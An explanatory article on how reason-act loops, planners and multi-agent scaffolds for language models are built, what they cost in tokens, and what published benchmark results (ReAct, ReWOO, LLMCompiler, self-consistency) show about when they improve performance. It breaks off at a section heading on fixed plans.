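# Reason-act loops and multi-agent workflows for language models: how they are built and when they improve performance

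## Language models, tools and the software around them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing and then fix its numerical parameters, called weights, so that every user gets the same model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Since 2022, researchers and companies have increasingly built software around these models that lets a model look things up, run code and correct itself, or that splits a job among several model instances with different duties. In a reason-act loop, one model alternates between writing out its reasoning and using a tool until it has an answer. The standard example is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022. In a multi-agent workflow, several instances pass work to one another. Both designs use more computation than asking the model once, often many times more, and the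 evidence on whether they give better answers is mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what experimenters compared them with.

### Tokens, prompts and the context window

Models read and write tokens, which are short strings of characters. Common words are usually one token and rare words several. A model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces its reply one token at a time, with each token depending on the text before it. Providers charge by the token, so a system's cost is usually measured in tokens.

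The context window is the most text a model can take into account in one call. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, likens it to a "working memory" and says it includes the reply as well as the prompt. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's estimate. The instructions, the description of every available tool, the tools' output and the model's own reasoning all count towards the limit, according to Anthropic's documentation.

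A model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. If the tenth call depends on something from the first, other software has to put that text back into the prompt, and it has to leave something out when the context window fills up.

### Reasoning in writing

Because each token depends on the text before it, a model can often do better by writing intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by putting eight problems with worked solutions before the question. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

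Writing out the working before the answer more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but small models gained nothing. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when Wei and colleagues had the model print a row of dots in place of the working, or give the working after the answer. So the extra tokens alone did not help, and the model needed the steps in its context when it wrote the answer.

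A reasoning model does this without examples, because its developers have trained it to think at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such training run. For each question, the developers sampled 16 responses, scored them by fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and the reasoning was marked off in the required format, and adjusted the weights to make the better responses more likely. They did not tell the model how to reason, but its responses grew longer throughout training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The tokens that such a model writes before its answer are called thinking tokens, and they can account for most of its cost.

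### Tools, agents and scaffolds

A tool is any function that other software can run for a language model, such as a web search, a database query or a program that executes code. The model itself can only write text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments (for example, the name of a search engine and a query). Other software then runs the search and puts the result into the next prompt.

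That other software is the scaffold, which builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the history and determines when to stop. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and executes its requests. It acknowledges, though, that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms. The broad sense, which covers everything except the model, is more convenient for measuring performance because experimenters usually swap the whole package at once.

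*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists six jobs for the scaffold: shaping what the model observes, selecting what enters the context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking results and permissions. A weak scaffold can fail at any of these even when the model is capable of the task. Anthropic therefore notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the scaffold together.

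### Five roles, one model

Suppose someone asks which of two companies filed its latest annual report first.

- A planner breaks the question into steps: find the filing date of company A, find that of company B, compare them.
- A tool-caller picks a tool, say a search of the securities regulator's database, fills in the company's name and the year, and returns what comes back.
- A reasoner draws conclusions from the results, for instance that A filed on 14 February and B on 1 March.
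- A critic checks the work and can send it back, perhaps because one date belongs to a corrected version of the report.
- A reporter writes the reply, that company A filed first, with both dates.

Real systems divide the work differently and use other names. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists planners, executors, interpreters and critics among the typical roles. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use a planner, a row of workers and an aggregator, which does the reporter's job.

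One model can play every role, because a role is only a prompt, a set of tools and part of the history. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a scaffold that uses one model in two roles. The model first acts as planner and writes a plan without any tools. It then acts as executor, with a new prompt that contains the finished plan but not the planner's deliberations, along with a search tool, a code sandbox and a text editor.

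How many agents a system has is partly a matter of definition. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call a system single-agent when one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop, even if it uses tools or criticises its own work. A multi-agent system has several instances that communicate through messages or a shared memory. By this definition, a critic that works inside the same running history is part of the same agent, while a critic that has its own history and receives only a draft is a second agent. The difference matters for performance because the receiver lacks any information that the sender leaves out of the message.

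### The tests

Researchers measure these systems on shared sets of tasks, or benchmarks. Kim and colleagues draw a useful line between static tests, which a model can answer in one go, and agentic ones, where even the best single reply falls well short of what a system can do by acting and observing. Eight benchmarks come up again and again:

- HotpotQA has questions whose answers depend on facts from more than one document.
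- ALFWorld is a text-only simulated household, where the agent types commands to do chores such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf.
- GAIA has 466 tasks for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty, that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.
- SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real reported problem in a popular Python project; a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others.
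- Terminal-Bench sets whole technical jobs on a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source.
- BrowseComp-Plus asks for information that the agent has to locate across many websites.
- Finance Agent sets the work of an entry-level financial analyst, including searches of company filings.
- PlanCraft takes place in the game Minecraft, where the agent must plan how to craft an item from the materials it has.

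### Self-consistency

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to ask it several times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the reasoning varied. They then ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. If the samples give answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

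$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer $a$ with the most votes. The idea is that there are many ways to go wrong and they tend to end in different places, while correct lines of reasoning end in the same one. On GSM8K the vote took PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The samples never see each other, so nothing in this gain comes from communication. The method does need answers that software can count. Two good essays, or two working repairs to a program, will rarely match word for word.

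Voting over several samples helps newer models less on easy questions. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) drew 20 samples per HotpotQA question from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which used about 20 times the tokens and raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. Loo had another model call choose among the samples instead of counting votes, so this was not quite the original method. But the DeepSeek model above went from 77.9% to 86.7% on the AIME with self-consistency, so the method still helped considerably on problems that a single attempt often gets wrong.

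### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A claim that some scaffold "improves performance" can rest on quite different experiments.

When a scaffold is compared with the bare model, the bare model gets one prompt and no tools. It has to answer the filing-date question from whatever it learned in training, and it cannot run the tests on SWE-bench Verified. A large gain from the scaffold is therefore unsurprising and mostly measures access to information and feedback. The comparison does not show whether the planner or the critic contributed.

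Some experiments run the same model under different scaffolds. The model can act under each of them, but the software organises the work differently. Starace ran five models under three scaffolds on the two easier levels of GAIA. For Claude Opus 4.7 on Level 2, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. Such experiments isolate the effect of the scaffold only as far as everything else stays the same, and Starace's plain reason-act scaffold had a different web tool from the other two.

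If a multi-agent system uses no more compute than a single agent, any advantage it has must come from the division of labour. Tran and Kiela fix the total number of thinking tokens, so if a planner sets out $k$ steps under a budget $B$, each worker gets $B/k$, while the single agent has all of $B$ for one line of reasoning. Kim and colleagues instead match the maximum number of iterations. Systems matched on one resource can still differ widely on another. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that an experimenter could match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Counting model calls can seriously understate the compute used. In one of the paper's experiments, five copies of a model debated for three rounds, which took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers, because each copy had to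 read the others' messages.

Many published comparisons match nothing at all. They set a team of agents against one greedy answer, meaning a single reply in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. A win of that sort could come from communication, from the extra samples or from the extra thinking, and the experiment cannot say which. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi grades the alternatives by what they can show:

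| Opponent of the multi-agent system | What a result can show |
|---|---|
| One greedy answer | That the whole system beats a single cheap reply, for whatever reason |
| Several independent samples, costs unmatched | Whether communication adds anything to repeated attempts |
| A system under the same declared limit | Who does better under that limit, and only for that resource |
| A curve of accuracy against cost | Who does better at the cost the multi-agent system actually ran up |

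A comparison is evidence of a gain from the agents only if the baseline they outperformed used at least as much compute as they did. The comparison rules out a gain if a baseline performed as well as the agents with no more compute.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results from Choi and colleagues (2025). Averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0% and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. A plain vote over the five agents' opening answers, given before any of them had read another's, scored 74.7%. The debate therefore beat a single run, but it used more computation than the vote and scored lower.

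Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a greedy answer and the study also reported a baseline that used sampled answers. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 original advantages over the greedy answer had exceeded statistical noise, so weak experiments account for much of the reversal. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of reversals could well be lower in the wider literature.

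## The reason-act loop

A model that reasons in writing without tools takes every fact from its own weights, so one wrong date can spoil all the reasoning that follows. ReAct, short for "reason" and "act", lets the model look things up while it reasons. Its components already existed in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting supplied the written reasoning. WebGPT, a language model from 2021, browsed the web to answer questions after expensive training on human feedback. SayCan had a language model propose actions for a robot and used a second model to re-rank them by what the robot's surroundings allowed. Inner Monologue fed the results of a robot's actions back into the prompt so the model could respond to them.

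### Thoughts, actions and observations

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from an ordinary agent. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a set $A$, for example a search. It bases the choice on its context, the record of everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is called a thought. When the agent takes an ordinary action $a_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the context becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. A thought doesn't affect the environment and produces no observation, so the context becomes $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

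A thought therefore cannot bring in a new fact. It can still improve the next action, because the model chooses that action based on the preceding text, and a line noting that the mug is found but still dirty is easier to use than forty lines of household log. Yao and colleagues list several uses for thoughts: splitting a goal into parts, extracting the relevant sentence from an observation, tracking progress, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Bad thoughts also stay in the context. In one ALFWorld game that ReAct had lost, the researchers deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the model then won.

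Yao and colleagues taught PaLM-540B the format without changing its weights, by putting a few complete trajectories, written by hand, at the start of the prompt. For question answering, every action came with a thought. ALFWorld games can run past fifty steps, so there the model chose when to generate a thought.

### The loop as code

The scaffold's part of the work is short enough to write out:

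```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat up to max_steps times:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context            # thought and action
    if reply gives a final answer:
        return the answer
    observation = run(reply.action)
    add observation to context
    if the environment reports that the task is over:
        return the result
return "no answer"
```

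In the 2022 version, the model gave its final answer through an action called finish. The step limit was seven for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, a benchmark where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports, refutes or does not settle a claim. Yao and colleagues found that more steps did not help. Of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used every allowed step.

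Most current scaffolds drop the finish action. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an episode ends when the task is done, when the agent has used up its step budget, or when the model replies without calling a tool. Under the last rule, a turn that contains only a thought ends the run, so the model has to include a tool call with each thought to continue.

Step budgets vary between papers, even on the same benchmark. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* allows 49 steps on ALFWorld, and *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) allows 25. A game that takes 30 steps can be won only under the first budget.

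### A worked trajectory

One of the six examples in the HotpotQA prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The agent has two tools besides finish. Search returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. Lookup returns the next sentence containing a given phrase on that page. A shortened version of the trajectory follows.

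| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area the eastern sector extends into, then its elevation | Search: Colorado orogeny | A mountain-building episode in and around Colorado |
| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector, so look for it | Lookup: eastern sector | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search: High Plains | The name covers two different regions |
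| 4 | The American region is the right one | Search: High Plains (United States) | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | Finish: 1,800 to 7,000 ft | |

At step 5 the model reads the whole table so far. Yao and colleagues made their acting-only baseline by deleting only the thoughts from these same examples, so both prompts contain the same actions and facts.

### The 2022 results

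The loop alone was not a clear success on the two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA is scored by the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and FEVER by accuracy.

| Method, all with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
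| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat acting alone by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. It also beat chain of thought on FEVER. But on HotpotQA, ReAct with access to Wikipedia scored slightly below the same model answering from memory with no reasoning.

To see why, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories each from ReAct and from chain of thought and labelled them by hand. Invented facts or reasoning appeared in 56% of chain of thought's failures and in none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and in another 23% of ReAct's failures the search had returned nothing useful. In most of the rest, the answer was right but worded differently from the reference. With only 50 ReAct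 failures sampled, the true rate of invention among them could be several percent, and 6% of ReAct's correct answers did rest on something invented, but the contrast with chain of thought is still large. Looking things up gave ReAct's facts a basis in sources, but the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation seems to have made its reasoning worse. The search tool was also deliberately weak, since it mostly needed the exact name of a page.

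The two methods failed on different questions, so combining them worked best. One combination ran ReAct and switched to self-consistency if ReAct reached the step limit. The other ran self-consistency first and switched to ReAct only if the most common answer had less than half the votes. Either combination needed only three to five samples to match plain self-consistency with 21. Specialised systems trained on these benchmarks still scored far higher, at 67.5 and 89.5.

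The gains were larger on tasks that consist of acting. On 134 ALFWorld games, the best of six ReAct prompts won 71%, the best acting-only prompt won 45%, and BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, won 37%. Choosing the best of six prompts by their scores on the test games overstates a method's performance. ReAct's prompts averaged 57%, but even the worst won 48%, more than the best results for acting-only prompting and BUTLER. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for acting-only prompting, about 29% for agents trained for the shop, and 59.6% for human experts.

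In another ALFWorld test, Yao and colleagues limited the model's thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, in the style of Inner Monologue, and the best score fell from 71% to 53%. The model lost track of which subgoals it had finished, and it no longer reasoned about where in a house an object was likely to be.

### Were the thoughts responsible?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that they were. They reran ReAct on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, kept the games and the loop as they were, and rewrote the examples in the prompt. A longer version by the same team, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added an acting-only baseline and WebShop. The main changes were these:

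- They gathered all the thoughts in an example into one block at the start, so that the example no longer alternated between thinking and acting.
- They replaced the useful thoughts with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They swapped one or both examples for examples of a different household task. In the original prompts, both always showed the same type of task as the game at hand.

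The 2025 version reports these percentages of games won:

| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Thoughts at start | Placebo | One other-task example | Two other-task examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 6.6 |

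The GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games and the other two played 60. The 95% intervals extend about ten points either way, so many of the smaller differences could be noise, but those in the last column could not. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's gains came from the close match between example and task, and that the model was doing something like retrieval, finding the most similar solved example in its prompt and copying its structure.

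Missing commands can explain part of the collapse. The ALFWorld prompt consists of a one-line instruction followed by examples, so the model can learn the game's commands only from the examples. For a game about heating food, the swapped prompt showed two examples of putting things away, which did not include the command for heating. A model that has never seen that command will struggle however well it reasons. Missing commands cannot explain the whole collapse, however. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of placing one object and had to place two, it had seen every command it needed, but its success rate still fell from 52% to 9%.

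The similarity argument does not fully explain the 2022 result. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM the same example games with and without thoughts, so both prompts were equally similar to the task, yet ReAct scored 26 points higher. Similarity can explain why both versions scored as high as they did, but not the gap between them. The acting-only results are better evidence against thoughts, because the gap shrinks or reverses for newer models. GPT-4 won 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them, while Claude 3 Opus won 26 without and 34 with. Whether written thoughts helped therefore depended on the model, so the general claim that they help does not hold.

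The models' actions were also only loosely connected to their thoughts. The action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The WebShop results add little, because no model scored above 8% with any prompt, compared with the 40% reported in the 2022 paper. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were lower because their randomly drawn shopping tasks were less like the examples.

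All of these experiments kept the cycle of acting and observing, and every prompt included examples. They therefore cast doubt on the value of interleaved thoughts, but do not show whether a model does better when it can act and see the result. They also did not test a model that needs no examples. The models they used wrote thoughts only when the examples contained thoughts, and the scaffold capped each reply at 100 tokens. A reasoning model thinks without being shown how, so neither the placebo result nor the finding that thoughts are useful carries over to it.

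*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed search order, plus one observed fact about each container, is enough to solve ALFWorld games. Many agents also receive a list of valid actions at every step, as in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, and that list alone can reveal the fact. An agent without examples may therefore still get most of its help from the prompt.

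### Repeated actions

Yao and colleagues observed a frequent failure specific to ReAct, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action and never worked out a different next step. They counted these cases among the reasoning errors and suspected that the cause was their use of greedy decoding, which has no randomness that could break the repetition.

The structure of the loop also contributes to repeated failures. If an action fails and the environment returns only a message that nothing happened, the context now holds a failed attempt and almost no information about what to do instead. Repeating the action adds another copy of it to the context, and language models tend to continue patterns. This explanation is an inference from how the loop works, though later failures fit it. In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B won no ALFWorld games because it repeated incorrect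 actions until it ran out of steps.

Stronger models also repeat invalid actions when they get the format wrong. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 wrote their actions in a form that ALFWorld did not recognise and then kept repeating invalid actions, so the paper has no ReAct scores for either. Qwen3-235B completed the same loop and won 61% of its games. In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, GPT-4o scored zero because it put explanations before its actions, so the game could not read them. A score of zero caused by formatting is weak evidence of how well a model plans.

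A step limit caps the compute such a loop uses but does not help the model complete the task. Some scaffolds stop sooner. On one customer-service benchmark, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* ends the episode after ten tool errors. A scaffold can also compare each action with the last few and tell the model when it is repeating itself, which at least adds something new to the context. How well that works depends on whether the model responds to such feedback. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* found that released agents trained by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld mostly ignored reports that an action had failed.

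### The loop in 2026

The worked examples of 2022 served several purposes, most of which other mechanisms now serve. They showed the model how to format an action. Models with native function calling are trained to write tool calls in a fixed structure, so the scaffold no longer has to find an action inside free text. The examples also taught the available commands, which the tool descriptions now list. Finally, they showed the model when to think, but reasoning models think unprompted. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* therefore removes ReAct's separate think action, although it keeps the original ALFWorld examples.

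Reasoning models often return their thinking separately from the visible reply. If the scaffold sends back only the tool call and its result, the model starts the next step without the reasoning that led to the last one. In the notation above, the thought never enters $c_{t+1}$. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents sort scattered records into folders, uses a version of the loop called ReAct-FC, for function calls, which keeps the full history, including the model's reasoning. Keeping the reasoning adds tokens to every later call.

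The tools can be very simple. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses what it calls a minimal ReAct loop. The task goes in the first message, the model issues one command-line instruction at a time, and the scaffold appends each instruction and its output to the conversation. For software tasks, the scaffold does little else.

Benchmark designers like the loop because it has no separate planner or critic, and the same code can run almost any model that can call tools. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 8,000 callable functions, uses the same ReAct scaffold for every model to separate the model's ability from the design of the agent. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, averaged 50.1% across the benchmark and the weakest 27.7%. Because the scaffold was the same, this difference comes from the models. The plain loop is also the natural baseline for more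 elaborate systems, such as those that plan in advance. Ou and colleagues compared ReAct-FC with four public scaffolds for this purpose.

Papers use the name ReAct inconsistently, though. *Turbo Harness* (2026) calls the bare tool-calling loop "Default" and reserves "ReAct" for a version with worked examples and a required thought before each action, while other papers call the bare loop ReAct. Scores reported for ReAct can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct reached only 38.8% on ALFWorld, well below PaLM's 2022 score. It completed 95.8% of the tasks that require putting one object somewhere but none of those that require cleaning one. This gap looks more like trouble with particular commands than weak reasoning, but a reader would need the exact prompt to tell.

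### What the loop costs

Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the scaffold sends the whole context again at every step. Suppose the prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $s$ tokens of thought, action and observation. Call number $k$ reads $P + (k-1)s$ tokens, so over $n$ calls the model reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(P + (k-1)s\bigr) = nP + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,s.$$

With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens added per step, a ten-step loop reads 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens in total, of which the last call reads only 11,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so twenty steps take 230,000 tokens, about three and a half times as many. In practice, models read far more tokens than they write. For their 134 ALFWorld games, Bhambri and colleagues estimated 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens, or about 104,000 and 1,100 per game.

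Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits a reason-act loop, because each prompt is the previous one with text added at the end. Cached input costs roughly a tenth of the normal price, according to *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In the example, 54,000 of the 65,000 tokens are repeats. At a tenth of the price, they cost as much as 5,400 fresh tokens, so the total falls to the equivalent of 16,400, a saving of about 75%. Real savings will be somewhat smaller. Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, typically between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, so the first call or two may not qualify, and some providers charge separately for writing to the cache.

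*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how caching affects agents that research questions by searching the web. The best caching strategy for each model cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token of a reply by 6% to 31%. Most of the saving came from the agents' fixed starting prompt of 10,000 tokens. In a loop with a short prompt and a long history, the saving has to come from the history, so these results are less informative about that case.

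Caching lowers the price of rereading the context, but the context still fills the window just as fast. Caching is also easy to break, because if one character near the beginning changes, the provider has to process everything after it again. Zhang and colleagues describe a program, PrivateGPT, that never reused anything because it put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the top of its instructions. They found 120 caching defects in ten popular open-source agents, and 108 of them produced no error message, only higher bills and slower replies. In one case, the agent OpenClaw removed old images from its history after three turns to save space, but this changed text that the provider had already cached, so the provider had to process it again at full price.

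## The planner: setting out the steps before acting

A reason-act loop can respond to any unexpected result, but the model has to process the whole history at every step. A planner is a model call that writes out the steps first, and then other model calls or ordinary code carry them out.

### What a planner receives and produces

The planner's prompt contains at least the task and a description of each tool. *AgentX* (Tokal, Jha and colleagues, 2025) splits a task into stages and also shows the planner which stages are finished and which remain, so that it does not plan the same work twice. *PreFlect* (2026) uses earlier planning errors to look for weaknesses in a plan before the agent acts on it.

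The planner produces a set of steps. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), each step consists of a tool's name, its arguments and the reason for the call. If some steps need the results of others, the plan forms a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that depends on it. For the question of which of two companies filed its annual report first, a plan could look like this:

```
E1 = search("company A annual report filing date")
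E2 = search("company B annual report filing date")
E3 = compare(E1, E2)
```

E1 and E2 are placeholders for search results that do not exist yet. E3 depends on both, but neither search depends on the other.

AgentX gives the executor the plan as text in a new prompt, along with only the tools the plan uses. This shortens the prompt and leaves fewer wrong tools to choose from. In other designs, code reads the plan and runs the tool calls itself.

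A model that follows a plan does not necessarily do better. *The Default Trap* (2026) gave agents plans that differed in what to look up first. In one group of retail tasks, the plan shifted the agent's first choice by 93 percentage points, yet the success rate was 80.0% with no plan and 77.8% and 75.6% with the two plans. Across nine groups of tasks and models, the effect of a plan on the success rate ranged from a loss of 19.4 percentage points to a gain of 8.3.

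### A plan inside the prompt

The simplest design has no tools and no separate planner. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, found that GPT-3 skipped a necessary reasoning step in 12 of 100 school-level word problems. They replaced the usual instruction to think step by step with one to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. The model does all of this in one reply, so the plan is in its context when it starts on the solution.

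Asking for a plan raised average accuracy on six arithmetic benchmarks from 70.4% to 72.9%. Accuracy reached 76.7% when the prompt also told the model to list the relevant quantities and take care with calculations, so the plan accounts for less than half of the gain. Repeated sampling helped much more. On GSM8K, self-consistency with ten samples raised the longer prompt's accuracy from 58.7% to 73.7%. The step-by-step prompt reached 70.7% with the same number of samples, three points below the longer prompt. Reasoning models probably have less to gain from such a prompt.

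### Planning once and solving at the end

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, separated planning from tool use completely. The name stands for "reasoning without observation", and the system works in three stages:

1. The planner reads the task and tool descriptions and writes the whole plan, with a placeholder for each result.
2. Workers run the tool calls. Code replaces each placeholder with the real result as it arrives.
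3. The solver, a final model call, reads the task, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

Some steps in the plan can be model calls themselves, such as the comparison of two dates above.

The earlier example had a prompt of 2,000 tokens and ten steps of 1,000 tokens each. The planner reads 2,000 tokens and the solver reads 12,000, which makes 14,000 in total, against 65,000 for the loop. In general, with a prompt of $P$ tokens and $n$ steps of $s$ tokens, the two calls read

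$$P + (P + ns) = 2P + ns.$$

This grows in proportion to the number of steps, not with its square. Twenty steps take 24,000 tokens, compared with the loop's 230,000.

Prompt caching cuts the loop's cost to the equivalent of 16,400 fresh tokens, so planning once lowers the price by about 15% instead of 78%.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct and with a direct answer, using GPT-3.5 throughout:

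| Benchmark | Direct answer, % correct | ReAct, % correct | ReWOO, % correct | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K | 26.8 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQA | 52.8 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |

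ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens overall and was 2.6 points more accurate on average. The paper's text gives a gain of 4.4 points, which does not match its table. On TriviaQA and SportsUnderstanding, the model did best with no tools.

Surprisingly, a model can do better when it plans without seeing any results. Xu and colleagues examined 100 HotpotQA failures from each system and found faulty reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct also exceeded the model's 4,096-token context window in 18 of its failures, while ReWOO did so in none. Current models have far larger windows, so that part of ReWOO's advantage has mostly gone. Much of ReWOO's token saving on HotpotQA came from not resending the prompt's six worked examples at every step, as ReAct did. Many current scaffolds omit such examples.

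### Running independent steps at the same time

ReWOO's plan already records which steps depend on each other. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMCompiler, which uses the same kind of information to save time. Suppose someone asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches and a calculation that refers to their results. A task-fetching unit, which is ordinary code, sends out each step as soon as its inputs are ready, so both searches run at once. When they return, it puts the two values into the calculation and sends that out. After the last step, the system either answers or passes the results back to the planner for a new plan.

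On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, GPT-3.5 took 3.95 seconds with LLMCompiler and 7.12 with ReAct, at almost the same accuracy (62.0% and 62.5%). On a film recommendation task with eight independent searches, LLMCompiler cut the time from 20.5 to 5.5 seconds and the cost by a factor of 6.7, while accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.1%. But OpenAI's models could by then request several tool calls in one turn. An ordinary loop with that feature took 4.4 seconds on HotpotQA and 7.4 on the film task, so most of the speedup was available without a planner. The planner's remaining advantage was cost. On questions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, the loop needed a new model call for each round of tool calls and cost about two and a half times as much as LLMCompiler.

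With GPT-4 on WebShop, a simulated shop, LLMCompiler had a higher success rate than ReAct (55.6% against 35.2%) but was slower (26.7 seconds against 19.9). Kim, Moon and colleagues explain that ReAct tended to buy before it had seen enough, while LLMCompiler opened all ten search results and compared them. The gain therefore came from looking at more products, and a loop with a tool that opens every result might have matched it.

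### Where a fixed plan breaks

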